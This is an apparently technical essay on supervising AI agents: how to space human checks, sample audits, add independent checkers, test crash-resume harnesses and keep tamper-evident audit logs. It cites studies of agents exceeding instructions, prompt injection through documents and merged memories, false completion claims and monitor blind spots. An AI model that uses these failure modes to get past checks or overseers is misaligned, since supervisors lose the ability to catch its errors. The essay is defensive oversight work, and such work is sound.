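If every step in the five-step example has a 99% chance of success, the best schedule is one check at the end, with an expected time of 1.35 units. Checking every step would take 5.15 units. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the model's schedule had a check after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when they succeeded 99% of the time. When four steps in the middle were much less reliable than the others, the checks clustered there.

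For a long task with similar steps, the reasoning behind Young's formula for saving checkpoints also gives the approximate spacing of a person's checks. Confirming takes the place of saving, and each error costs diagnosis as well as rework. If ε is the chance that a step introduces a lasting error, the best number of steps between checks is about

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\varepsilon(d + r)}}$$

The error rate has to fall to a quarter of its value before checks can be twice as far apart. An agent that finishes 30% of ten-step tasks makes a mistake in about 11% of steps, and one that finishes 80% makes a mistake in about 2%. Checks on the better agent can therefore be a little more than twice as far apart.

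In the invoice job, suppose one invoice in 200 introduces a lasting error like the mistake about tax. Confirming or inspecting an invoice takes 3 minutes and redoing one takes 2, so the supervisor should check the latest invoice about once every 15 invoices. The 13 checks would take 39 minutes. The check at invoice 45 would reveal the mistake made at invoice 36. The supervisor would then need 18 minutes to trace it, and the agent would need 20 minutes to redo ten invoices. With only one check at the end, searching from the first invoice would take 108 minutes and the rework would take five and a half hours.

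*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* tested this kind of spacing on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though a program did the checking instead of a person. The model worked through chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers and got 4.9% of the steps wrong. When a check cost as much as one model call, the cheapest policy was to check every 4 steps. When a check cost four times as much, the cheapest policy was every 8 steps, and at sixteen times as much, it was once at the end. The researchers had predicted all three results from separate data. Error rates also varied sharply within a chain, so an average ε is only a starting point.

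An engineer can estimate the rates from the run itself. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an assumed record, such as 9 correct steps and 1 wrong one, and adding each verified result to it. After 40 more correct steps, the estimated share of correct steps rises from 90% to 98%, and checks can be less frequent.

People already seem to supervise in roughly this way. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. These figures do not show whether people step in at the right moments.

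### Errors that people miss

The model assumes that a person who looks at a wrong result will recognise it, but even in the formative study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

People are more likely to miss defects in an agent's work when nothing looks broken. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

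Frequent permission requests can make people less likely to catch a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. About 17% did so when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the result to argue for its automated alternative. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so people with more to lose might do better. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Some of that difference is because most commands are harmless, but a plan may also be a better point at which to ask a person to check.

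Adding more checks achieves little when the supervisor misses most errors. If 50 of 1,000 actions are wrong and the supervisor catches 13.6% of the errors, 43 still get through. The missed errors also enter the agent's record as successes, so the harness overestimates the agent's reliability and moves the checks further apart, which gives errors more time to spread. To avoid this, the harness should estimate reliability from a few steps that someone has examined thoroughly rather than from every approval.

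### The cost of an interruption

In the comparison, 77% of participants disagreed that the checks disrupted their work, but they had nothing else to do during their 15-minute session. A supervisor with other work to do might answer differently. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers interrupted while fixing a bug needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover, and those interrupted during architecture or security work needed 30 to 60 minutes.

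If a three-minute look at an invoice also requires 15 minutes of recovery, c rises from 3 minutes to 18. The best spacing between checks grows from about 15 invoices to about 38, and the supervisor checks five times instead of 13. The agent will do more faulty work before anyone notices, but the supervisor loses less of the day to checking.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate the burden of asking a person into the notification, the time spent answering and the delay to the task. They find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the person may answer while it continues. In the invoice job, the agent could ask about new bank details and go on reading other scans. If it then finds the answer in the company's records, it can withdraw the question, so the supervisor has been notified but doesn't have to spend time answering.

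### Actions that need a check whatever the schedule says

The model measures every mistake by the time needed to repair it. This works for a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, but not for a payment to a stranger's account, which the agent can't take back by redoing the step. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, but don't give a rule for choosing those actions.

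Such a rule can compare the expected loss with the cost of a check made before the action. Let e be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead anyway, c the full cost of the check including the interruption, and s the share of wrong actions that the supervisor would catch. L should be the loss that remains after the best available compensating action. Without a check, the expected loss is eL. With one, it is c + e(1 − s)L. The check is worth making if

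$$e\,s\,L > c$$

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for reviewing individual fields in scanned documents. It also warns that one confidence threshold cannot suit every field when the consequences of errors differ.

Suppose the supervisor's time costs $40 an hour, 2% of actions are wrong, and a careful three-minute check catches 80% of the errors. The check costs $2, so it is worth making when an error would cost more than $125. If the supervisor also needs 15 minutes to recover from the interruption, the check costs $12 and the threshold rises to $750. In either case, the supervisor should check a $5,000 payment to new bank details but not an e-mail that would cost $30 to correct.

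Whether an action is worth checking can change during a run, because the action may inherit an earlier mistake. If each invoice since the last check had a 0.5% chance of introducing a lasting error, the chance that the next e-mail is wrong rises from 2% to 8.6% after 14 invoices. A $2 check is then worthwhile even for an e-mail that would cost $30 to get wrong.

A mandatory check may add little to the total time, because the supervisor can move the other checks to fit around it. In the five-step example, suppose step 3 prepares a payment and step 4 sends it, so the supervisor has to check after step 3. The best schedule that includes this check has checks after steps 1, 3 and 5, and takes 7.82 units instead of 7.51.

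For some actions, an ordinary check is not enough. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent whose stored delivery address may be out of date. The agent can reasonably use the address for routine documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. They prove that as the possible loss grows, the best choice changes from acting, to checking first, to declining without a check. Declining becomes the best choice because an imperfect checker sometimes approves a wrong action, and when the possible loss is large enough, even that small risk is too great.

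Suppose there is a 2% chance the address is wrong, a $2 check gives the right answer 90% of the time, and not sending the item costs $50. The agent should go ahead if a mistake would cost less than about $430, check first if it would cost between $430 and about $21,100, and decline if it would cost more. The $430 threshold is higher than the simple rule would give because this check also stops one good delivery in ten. In supervised work, declining can mean the supervisor finds a more reliable check, such as phoning the customer, or arranges the delivery personally.

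The harness should apply these rules itself, because models differ widely in when they ask for help. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models evidence of how accurate their predictions were likely to be, and let them act or hand the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so when its accuracy was about 91%. Without that evidence, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. When GPT-5-mini was told how serious an error would be and allowed more reasoning, it made the better choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. The models tested were small or older, but the differences within one family are a good reason to test each new model before trusting it to decide when to ask.

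Irreversible actions seem to be rare enough for mandatory checks to be practical. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, although it used a model to classify them and almost half of the calls came from software engineering. The share can be higher in office work. In the invoice job, the agent can't take back the 20 e-mails, which make up 9% of the 220 entries and e-mails.

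## Keeping human validation affordable

The timing model schedules checks for one person watching one task, but many supervisors oversee several runs. Five agents working in parallel can finish five runs of 200 invoices in a day. At 3 minutes per invoice, one person would need 50 hours to check every item.

Validation effort is the human time spent checking work, finding errors and deciding what to do about them. For one batch it is roughly

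$$V = n\,c + k\,d + r$$

Here r is the time in minutes spent reading the work record, n is the number of items checked, c is the minutes spent checking each item, k is the number of errors found, and d is the minutes spent diagnosing each error. If the supervisor reads the record for 15 minutes, checks 60 invoices at 3 minutes each, and finds 2 errors that take 20 minutes each to diagnose, the total is 235 minutes, or just under four hours.

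### Checking a sample

Checking fewer items usually reduces the work of human validation the most. Developers already do this informally. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking rather than full review. If supervisors choose the items at random, they can calculate how much uncertainty remains about the ones they didn't check.

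In the invoice job, the acceptance checks marked 150 of the 200 invoices as complete. Checking a random 60 of them takes 3 hours. If D of N invoices are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of the wrong ones is

$$\binom{N-D}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

where each bracket counts the ways to choose the lower number of items from the upper number. With 5 wrong invoices among the 150, a sample of 60 would miss them all 7.4% of the time, and with 6 it would do so 4.4% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, a clean sample therefore leaves up to 5 wrong invoices possible.

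| Invoices marked complete | Random sample | Time | Wrong invoices still possible if the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60 | 3 hours | Up to 5 |
| 150 | 95 | 4 hours 45 minutes | Up to 2 |
| 150 | 143 | 7 hours 9 minutes | None |
| 200 | 60 | 3 hours | Up to 8 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 3 hours | Up to 95 |

After three hours of checking, a reviewer can be nearly as sure of the proportion of errors in a batch of 2,000 as in a batch of 200. The reviewer will be much less sure of the number of errors in the larger batch, and ruling out the last few takes almost as long as checking everything.

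One error in the sample of 60 raises the upper limit on faulty invoices among the 150 from 5 to 9. The supervisor must then check whether the same cause affected other invoices. A persistent fault, like the tax mistake, would show up within the first few checks, and searching for where it began would then be quicker than finishing the sample.

Random samples are poor at finding rare, expensive errors. If one of the 150 invoices carries a fraudster's bank details, the sample has only a 40% chance of including it. The supervisor can deal with this by sampling according to risk. Suppose 20 of the complete invoices are for large amounts or come from new suppliers:

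| Group | Invoices | Checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, large amount or new supplier | 20 | All 20 | 1 hour |
| Complete, all others | 130 | Random 40 | 2 hours |
| Partially complete | 30 | All 30 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Attempted | 20 | All 20 | 1 hour |

The plan still has 60 checks of complete invoices. If they reveal no errors, up to 7 invoices could be wrong instead of 5, but all 7 would be in the ordinary group. If an error costs $2,000 on a risky invoice and $50 on an ordinary one, the largest possible loss after a clean result falls from $10,000 to $350.

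The supervisor checks every partially complete invoice because each has an unresolved item that may need a decision. Three minutes per invoice is a cautious estimate, since 22 of the 30 depend on the same answer about one supplier's bank details. The whole plan takes five and a half hours instead of ten.

The 40 randomly chosen invoices should stay in the plan even if checking them rarely finds a problem, because risk rules cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. The harness should also draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that the selection for human review cannot affect the agent's work.

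### When a richer record saves time

A more detailed record increases r, so it has to save more time than it adds by reducing c or d. Suppose a log of every step adds 30 minutes of reading to the four-hour example and cuts each diagnosis from 20 minutes to 5. The log breaks even with two errors, saves an hour with six, and wastes half an hour with none. A link from each entry to its scan is a more reliable way to save time. If it saves half a minute per check, it saves 30 minutes over 60 checks even when every invoice is right. The harness can also keep the step log hidden until a check fails, so that the supervisor reads it only for those invoices.

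More detail doesn't reliably make people better at finding errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. The first group saw a typical display of steps, summaries and screenshots, and many found it long and repetitive. One participant used the agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The participant believed the log, which listed all three items as added, but the shopping cart held only two.

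Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably, and showing them a shorter summary of the process made this mistake more likely. The last study tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

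Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had more success with a graph of the finished run. Their software, Trace2Flow, draws each step as a box, with lines showing where its data went. A user can open a box to see the step's input and output, or rerun the step. Twenty people who used agents at least weekly reviewed finished runs in 46 sessions. In 23 sessions they had only the chat, with the original request, a progress list and the results. In the other 23 they also had the graph. Participants judged the run correctly in 15 sessions with the graph and 7 without it.

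How they checked seems to have mattered as much as what they had in front of them:

| What the participant did | Correct with chat only | Correct with chat and graph |
|---|---|---|
| No visible checking | 0 of 3 | – |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 | – |
| Looked only at the graph | – | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at output and graph without comparing sources | – | 4 of 8 |
| Compared sources, such as the request and the output | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 |

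The graph helped participants most when an error changed the path of the data. When two groups of news articles went to each other's destinations, 5 of 6 participants noticed with the graph and 1 of 6 without it. The graph helped little when the agent treated a fictional place as a European city while screening job applicants, because the steps themselves looked normal. Three of 6 participants caught that error with the graph and 2 of 6 without it. One participant accepted the faulty screening after counting three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet.

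The numbers in the table are small enough that the gap between 11 of 13 and 4 of 8 could be chance. Participants also chose their own way of checking, so the careful ones may have been better judges to begin with. Every run contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored perfectly, and the study can't show how often the graph causes false alarms. Wu and colleagues did not report how long the reviews took, so it is unclear whether the graph reduces validation effort or only makes the same effort more effective.

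For invoices, a graph of 200 nearly identical sequences would mostly add to the reading. A screen showing the scan, the entry and the supervisor's instructions side by side would encourage the same comparison with less effort.

### Sharing an expert between runs

Diagnosis often needs someone who knows the system well, and several runs may need that person at once. Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*, treat this as a queueing problem. When a run fails, the harness can ask an expert where the fault lies or let the agent try a repair from a saved checkpoint. A later checkpoint keeps more finished work, so the repair takes less work, but the repair fails if the fault is in the part the agent keeps.

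In a simplified version of their model, the value of first trying a repair from checkpoint k, with B experts available, is

$$Q_k(B) = U_k + q_k \max(0,\ \Delta_k - \theta_B)$$

U_k is the value of the attempt if no expert helps later, and q_k is the probability that the repair fails. Δ_k is the net value of a diagnosis after that failure. θ_B is the value the other runs lose if the expert spends the time on this one.

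Hiring another expert lowers θ_B, because fewer runs have to go without one. Restarting from a late checkpoint then becomes less risky, since an expert is more likely to be available if the repair fails. The best plan can therefore be to keep more work, even though the first repair is more likely to fail. The proof requires that, without an expert, the best response to a failed repair is to rebuild everything. Zhou and colleagues also give an example where this condition doesn't hold and easier access to an expert leads the system to keep less work.

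One of their worked cases involves two identical jobs of four stages that start at different times. A finished job is worth 10, a diagnosis costs 0.7 and a full rebuild costs 2.6. Their inputs give these costs for the first job:

| First repair | Chance that it works | Average cost if no expert is free later | Average cost if an expert is free later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one stage | 86% | 1.27 | 1.27 |
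| Keeps three stages | 50% | 1.40 | 1.13 |

With one expert, the first job should keep one stage, because the expert's time is better spent on the second job. With two experts, the first job should keep three stages. The top row doesn't change because a failed repair there already proves that the fault is in the first stage, so a diagnosis would add nothing.

This effect was hard to find in a larger simulation. When Zhou and colleagues increased the pool from one expert to three, the main change was a rise from 44% to 89% in the share of jobs where a diagnosis was requested before the first repair. The amount of work stayed the same in all 801 jobs that began with an unaided repair under both pool sizes. The number of expert hours also rose, although it fell in another of the small worked cases. A company therefore can't use the number of requests it had before hiring to predict how much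 expert time it will need afterward.

At the heaviest load, a policy of asking an expert about every failure finished only 37% of jobs on time, because runs sat in the queue until their deadlines passed. The best selective policy finished 89% on time.

Zhou and colleagues also used records of real repair attempts on 177 software defects from 11 code repositories. Five models had tried to fix each defect, with and without a diagnostic report. The researchers then simulated deadlines and a queue for two experts. Compared with fully automated recovery, selective diagnosis raised the share of repairs finished on time by 3.27 percentage points and net value (the value of finished work minus costs) by 1.85%.

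The second figure is very uncertain. The average gain was 0.0109 per defect, where a timely repair was worth 1, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.0571 to a gain of 0.0354. No human expert took part; a model wrote the reports using the correct repairs. Each defect also had only one checkpoint, so this test provides no evidence about how much work to keep.

For a supervisor with several invoice runs, the model suggests letting the agent try a repair that keeps most of its work if the supervisor can look at a failed repair within minutes. If nobody will be available until Monday, returning to an earlier checkpoint is probably better.

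### Checkers with the same blind spots

An automated checker can cheaply review every item and leave only the doubtful ones to the supervisor. A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose 10 invoices are wrong and each of two checkers misses 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, on average 0.4 wrong invoices get past both. If they miss the same errors, the average is 2, the same as with one checker.

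Shi and DiFranzo (2026) explain in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checker can share the agent's blind spots if it uses the same model, reads the same conversation and documents, or pursues the same goal. A person who sees only the agent's summary has a similar problem. In 63 public papers and documents about agents, they found only four that clearly described an independent checker, though one person classified most of the documents and the systems may have unpublished controls.

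The evidence is mixed on whether using a different model helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers of agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. These studies used different tasks and different measures of overlap, so an engineer can't assume that any of their figures apply to invoices.

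Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the remedy by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than the original model.

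Changing what the checker reads can also help. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a separate model, the checker, approves or blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that these cannot influence its decision. The checker did worse in Anthropic's tests when it also received the explanations and tool results. The version described still missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

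In the invoice job, a second model that reads the agent's notes would probably accept the agent's mistaken rule about tax. A program that reads the total from the original scan is more likely to catch the error.

### Approval by habit

People miss things too, and repetition makes them miss more. Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in an earlier account by Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

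Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same 1,053 cases from the test with planted dangerous commands. Auto mode stopped 937 of the commands, and the testers stopped 143. Auto mode had missed only 6 of those 143, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' successes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. At least in this experiment, people added little because they tended to catch commands that auto mode also caught.

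*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 real-world reviews of agent-written code by 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code fell in the same repositories over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

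The agents may have improved, in which case it would make sense to approve more of their code. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and could not rule this out. They favour habit as the explanation because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Workload may have contributed, since the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

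Habit also makes sampling less reliable, because the earlier limits assume that the supervisor recognises every wrong invoice. If the supervisor catches 80% of errors and finds none in a sample of 60 from 150, up to 7 of the 150 invoices could be wrong, instead of 5. If the supervisor caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 50 could be wrong. Sixty careful checks spread over two days may therefore catch more errors than 150 hurried ones in an afternoon.

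Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the person who checks the work should not benefit from its approval. Designers should also be careful about letting the harness learn from past decisions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests, sometimes under time pressure. If the harness treats those clicks as preferences, it will permanently allow actions that a tired supervisor approved out of habit.

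### More checks or better-placed ones

Some of the evidence favours asking people more often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared individual permission requests with rules users wrote in advance. In its initial sample of 94 people, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than individual requests did. A person can also know things that no checker has access to, such as whether a supplier telephoned about its new bank account. Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

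The opposing view is that attention is limited and every unnecessary request uses some of it up. In the same experiment on overreach, people who received individual requests still approved 40% of the actions they should have refused. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that asking more often can make a system less safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything automatically. In 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms now pause before consequential actions, but approval of every action is already showing strain.

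The two sides disagree mainly about how well people hold up under many requests and how well a harness can pick out the actions that matter. Let s₁ be the share of harmful actions that the supervisor catches when asked about everything, and s₂ the share caught among a selected few. If the selection includes a share g of all harmful actions, fewer checks protect better when

$$g\,s_2 > s_1$$

Suppose the supervisor catches 10% of harmful actions when asked to review all 220 entries and e-mails, but 80% of those included when asked to review a selection of 20. Reviewing the selection then catches more harmful actions overall if it includes more than one in eight of them. If the supervisor stays alert and catches 70% even among 220, the selection has to include more than seven in eight, which few harnesses could guarantee.

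Anthropic's figures suggest that most people asked about routine commands are closer to the first case, so fewer, better-placed checks look like the right default. They are a bad choice for any danger the selection rule leaves out entirely, because g for that danger is zero however carefully the supervisor looks. A supervisor can guard against this by personally approving every change of bank details, leaving routine entries to the automated checks, and examining a random sample of the actions nobody was asked about.

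## Testing the mechanisms and auditing a run

Most of these mechanisms do nothing visible until a run goes wrong, so a team can use a harness for months without learning that it sends emails twice after a crash. To find such faults earlier, the team has to cause failures itself, on a small job where mistakes have no real consequences.

Five invoices, two of them with disagreements, are enough to test the invoice agent. The agent works against test copies of the accounting system and the mail server, which keep their own list of every request they accept. The tester counts effects in that list because a harness's state can look correct even after the harness has run a step twice, as happened with CrewAI. A correct run leaves five entries and two e-mails.

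The list needs its own test. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan stopped a program just before it recorded an effect, just after it recorded the effect, and after the framework had also saved. His list held zero, one and one effects respectively, as it should. He also withdrew an early finding that CrewAI wrote no checkpoint files in one configuration, because it did write them after he pinned every package version. The team should therefore repeat the tests after each upgrade.

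### Six tests

| Test | What to count | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process after every save | Entries and e-mails in the outside list; runs that never finish | Five entries, two e-mails and a finished run every time |
| Stop it in the middle of an external effect | Copies of that entry or e-mail | Exactly one, or at most one with the outcome recorded as "unknown" |
| Deliver one approval twice | Effects, and recorded uses of the approval | One of each, and an error message for the second delivery |
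| Change code or permissions during a pause | Later actions that relied on the old version or permission | None |
| Exhaust each limit | Amount used when the run stops, with and without a crash on the way | Never above the limit, and the supervisor receives the open items |
| Submit a false claim of completion | Items marked complete that the test copies show as unfinished | None |

If the harness saves six times per invoice, stopping once after every save across five invoices takes 30 runs, or five hours at ten minutes each. The tester can shorten this by recording the model's replies once and playing them back, which also makes each failure reproducible. A few runs should still use a live model, because only a live model rewrites a request after a crash. Some stops should also fall inside a step, since pydantic-graph could resume after a crash between steps but not during one.

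In the second test, the mail server is set to lose the request, accept it without replying, or hold it and accept it a minute after the harness has restarted. The last case is the hardest because the resumed harness finds nothing in the sent mail and sends the e-mail again, and then the server accepts the first request. A server that recognises idempotency keys will drop the second copy. Without keys, the harness cannot tell a lost request from a late one, so it passes the test if it sends nothing more, records the outcome as unknown and asks the supervisor.

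The tester should deliver the approval twice in succession and also from two processes at once. The approved step should include a delay of several seconds, because LangGraph's duplicates arose while that step was still running. The tester should count uses of the approval separately from effects, since a key may stop the second e-mail even though the harness has used one approval twice, which makes the approval trail wrong. The harness should also report the rejected delivery. LangGraph silently ignores a late answer, so the sender may think it had an effect.

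To test how the harness handles a code change, the tester can pause a run that has stored a fraud score, change the scoring tool's scale and resume the run. The harness passes if it finishes the run on the old version or refuses to continue. To test how it handles a permission change, the tester revokes the approver's rights during the pause, and the harness passes only if it refuses to continue.

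Each limit needs its own test run with a low setting, such as $1, ten steps or one e-mail. To test the time limit, the tester runs a command that hangs. The tester then repeats each run with a crash halfway. According to UK AISI, when a run resumes after a crash, Inspect restores the usage counted against the whole run's limits, but not limits that an agent has set for part of its work. A team that tested only the overall budget would therefore not notice that a crash had removed the limit on each invoice.

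In the last test, a script replaces the agent. It enters three of the five invoices, reports that all five are complete, and tries to write "complete" directly into the work record. The record should show three complete and two open, and the log should show the refused write. The tester should then run the script again with the accounting system switched off and check that no item becomes complete.

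Most of these tests give the same result every time, so one run per version is enough. Tests with live models or competing processes need many more. In one set of 40 live runs per model, Khan saw no duplicate effects but could conclude only that the true rate was below about 9%. Lowering that limit to 1% by the same method would take about 380 runs without a duplicate.

### When refusing is the right result

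Each test case where the harness should refuse needs a matching case that differs in one fact and where it should proceed, as in Zhang and Liu's tests. Otherwise, a harness that always stops could pass.

| The harness should refuse | The harness should continue |
|---|---|
| The approval expired an hour ago. | The approval expires in an hour. |
| One character of the stored e-mail differs from the approved text. | The stored e-mail matches. |
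| Somebody has altered the checkpoint. | The checkpoint is intact. |
| The bank cannot say whether a payment went through. | The bank lists the payment, so the agent goes on without paying again. |
| Another process is still working on the run. | That process has ended. |

When a tool refuses to resume a run, it should leave the run in a state that someone can repair. Inspect will not resume if the user has changed the method for saving a sandbox since the first checkpoint. The error message includes the sandbox's name and both methods, and the user can restore the old setting and resume. If the chosen checkpoint contains no record of a sandbox, Inspect will not substitute an older or unrelated snapshot.

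### What an auditor needs from the log

Tests show how the harness behaves in failures that somebody anticipated. After any other failure, an auditor has to reconstruct what happened, and the log should make three questions easy to answer.

| Question | Log entry for invoice 110 |
|---|---|
| Who approved what? | The supervisor approved this exact e-mail on Thursday at 10:14. The harness has used the approval once. |
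| From which state did the run continue? | It resumed at 10:15 from checkpoint 109 under harness version 4.2. No e-mail had gone out since that checkpoint. |
| What evidence closed the item? | The entry's number, both totals, the message number from the outbox, and the result and time of each check. |

The harness writes these entries to an append-only log, which accepts new records but no changes to old ones. The agent has no permission to write to this log. Each record contains a hash of the record before it, so if someone edits or removes an old record, the hashes after it no longer match. These hashes do not protect against someone who replaces the whole log and recomputes every hash, or who cuts off the newest records. The harness should therefore regularly send the latest hash to a place that the log's administrator cannot edit.

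An auditor cannot answer the three questions from a log of the agent's own summaries. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" would have appeared in its own summaries as waiting for a reply. An agent usually does not know that it was restored from a checkpoint, so it cannot name the state it continued from. Its summaries may also repeat text that an attacker planted. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line with a false source made a simple source check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to match each tool result to a call that the harness had issued.

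Missing log fields also cause false alarms. In the same study, researchers ran an automatic monitor over existing agent logs, which rarely included approvals and never included times. The monitor caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs did not show that somebody had approved the action.

### Following information between stores

Even a complete list of tool calls leaves out how the agent came to believe something. Shah and Kathrotia's audit design, published in November 2026, therefore adds a record each time the harness moves information from one store to another. They distinguish four stores that an agent reads and writes:

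- **Working context:** the text in front of the model, together with its cache.
- **Session history:** the full transcript of the run.
- **Environment:** the files, programs and outside systems the agent acts on.
- **Persistent memory:** notes that survive from one run to the next.

The harness keeps approvals and the audit log in a fifth place that the agent cannot change. Between the stores there are eight kinds of transfer:

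| Transfer | What can go wrong | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads something from the environment. | It follows instructions planted in a document. | The source, how far to trust it, and a hash |
| The harness assembles the context. | A rule is only text, with no control that enforces it. | Hashes of the rules and memories, and the control behind each rule |
| The harness condenses the conversation. | A constraint or an invoice number disappears. | The constraints and identifiers before and after |
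| The agent writes to memory. | An unchecked claim becomes a stored fact. | The source, the writer and any check |
| The software merges memories. | The source of a claim disappears. | The entries that went into the new one |
| The agent acts. | It has no valid approval. | The request, the approval and the number of uses |
| The harness rolls back. | One store keeps what the others discarded. | The identifiers of all restored parts, and the effects that remain |
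| The agent delegates a task. | The second agent receives too much authority. | The task, its sources and the permissions passed on |

Errors from condensing and merging notes are especially easy to overlook because the resulting text still looks sensible. Suppose a supplier's e-mail says that the supervisor has already accepted its new bank details. The agent notes "according to the supplier, the new details are approved". The memory software then merges several notes into "new details approved", and the next run treats the supplier's claim as the supervisor's decision. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which this loss of source occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The unauthorised actions that followed were eliminated when each memory was stored with a label stating how much authority its source had.

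If the harness labels a summary with the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted, including the supervisor's instructions. The harness can avoid this by summarising trusted and untrusted text separately.

Most checks simply compare hashes and identifiers. A paraphrased constraint is harder to check, because only a model can judge whether "avoid the disputed suppliers" still means "do not write to these three companies". The harness should extract the supervisor's constraints before it reads any outside text, so that an instruction planted in that text cannot alter the list. Once the summary is written, a model checks whether it preserves each constraint, and ordinary code blocks the summary if one is missing.

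Shah and Kathrotia compared their records with two simpler kinds of log on 240 scripted runs. They planted a fault in 120 of the runs, such as an approval used again after a rollback or a memory that had lost its source.

| Log | Faults found | False alarms in 120 sound runs | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard events for each model and tool call | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
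| Transfer records, plain comparisons only | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Transfer records with model checks | 118 | 0 | 118 |

Removing the links between each piece of text and its sources reduced the number of faults traced to the right step from 118 to 58. The records were designed for the same kinds of fault that were planted in the tests, so a high score was likely. The experiment shows that the simpler logs lack the necessary fields, but real runs will also contain faults that nobody planned for.

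The average record was 524 bytes. If each of the 200 invoices involves ten transfers, the log for the whole job is about one megabyte. Screenshots need far more space, and the harness has to keep the originals because it cannot fetch an old screen again. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge two gaps in the design. An agent may find a route that the harness does not log, and an attacker may flood the log with events. Blocking every network route except the logged one closes much of the first gap.

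### Protecting stored checkpoints

A checkpoint holds the agent's instructions, files and pending approvals, so anyone who can change it may be able to control what the agent does next. Anyone who can read it may find customer data and passwords. Four risks need separate defences:

| Risk | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
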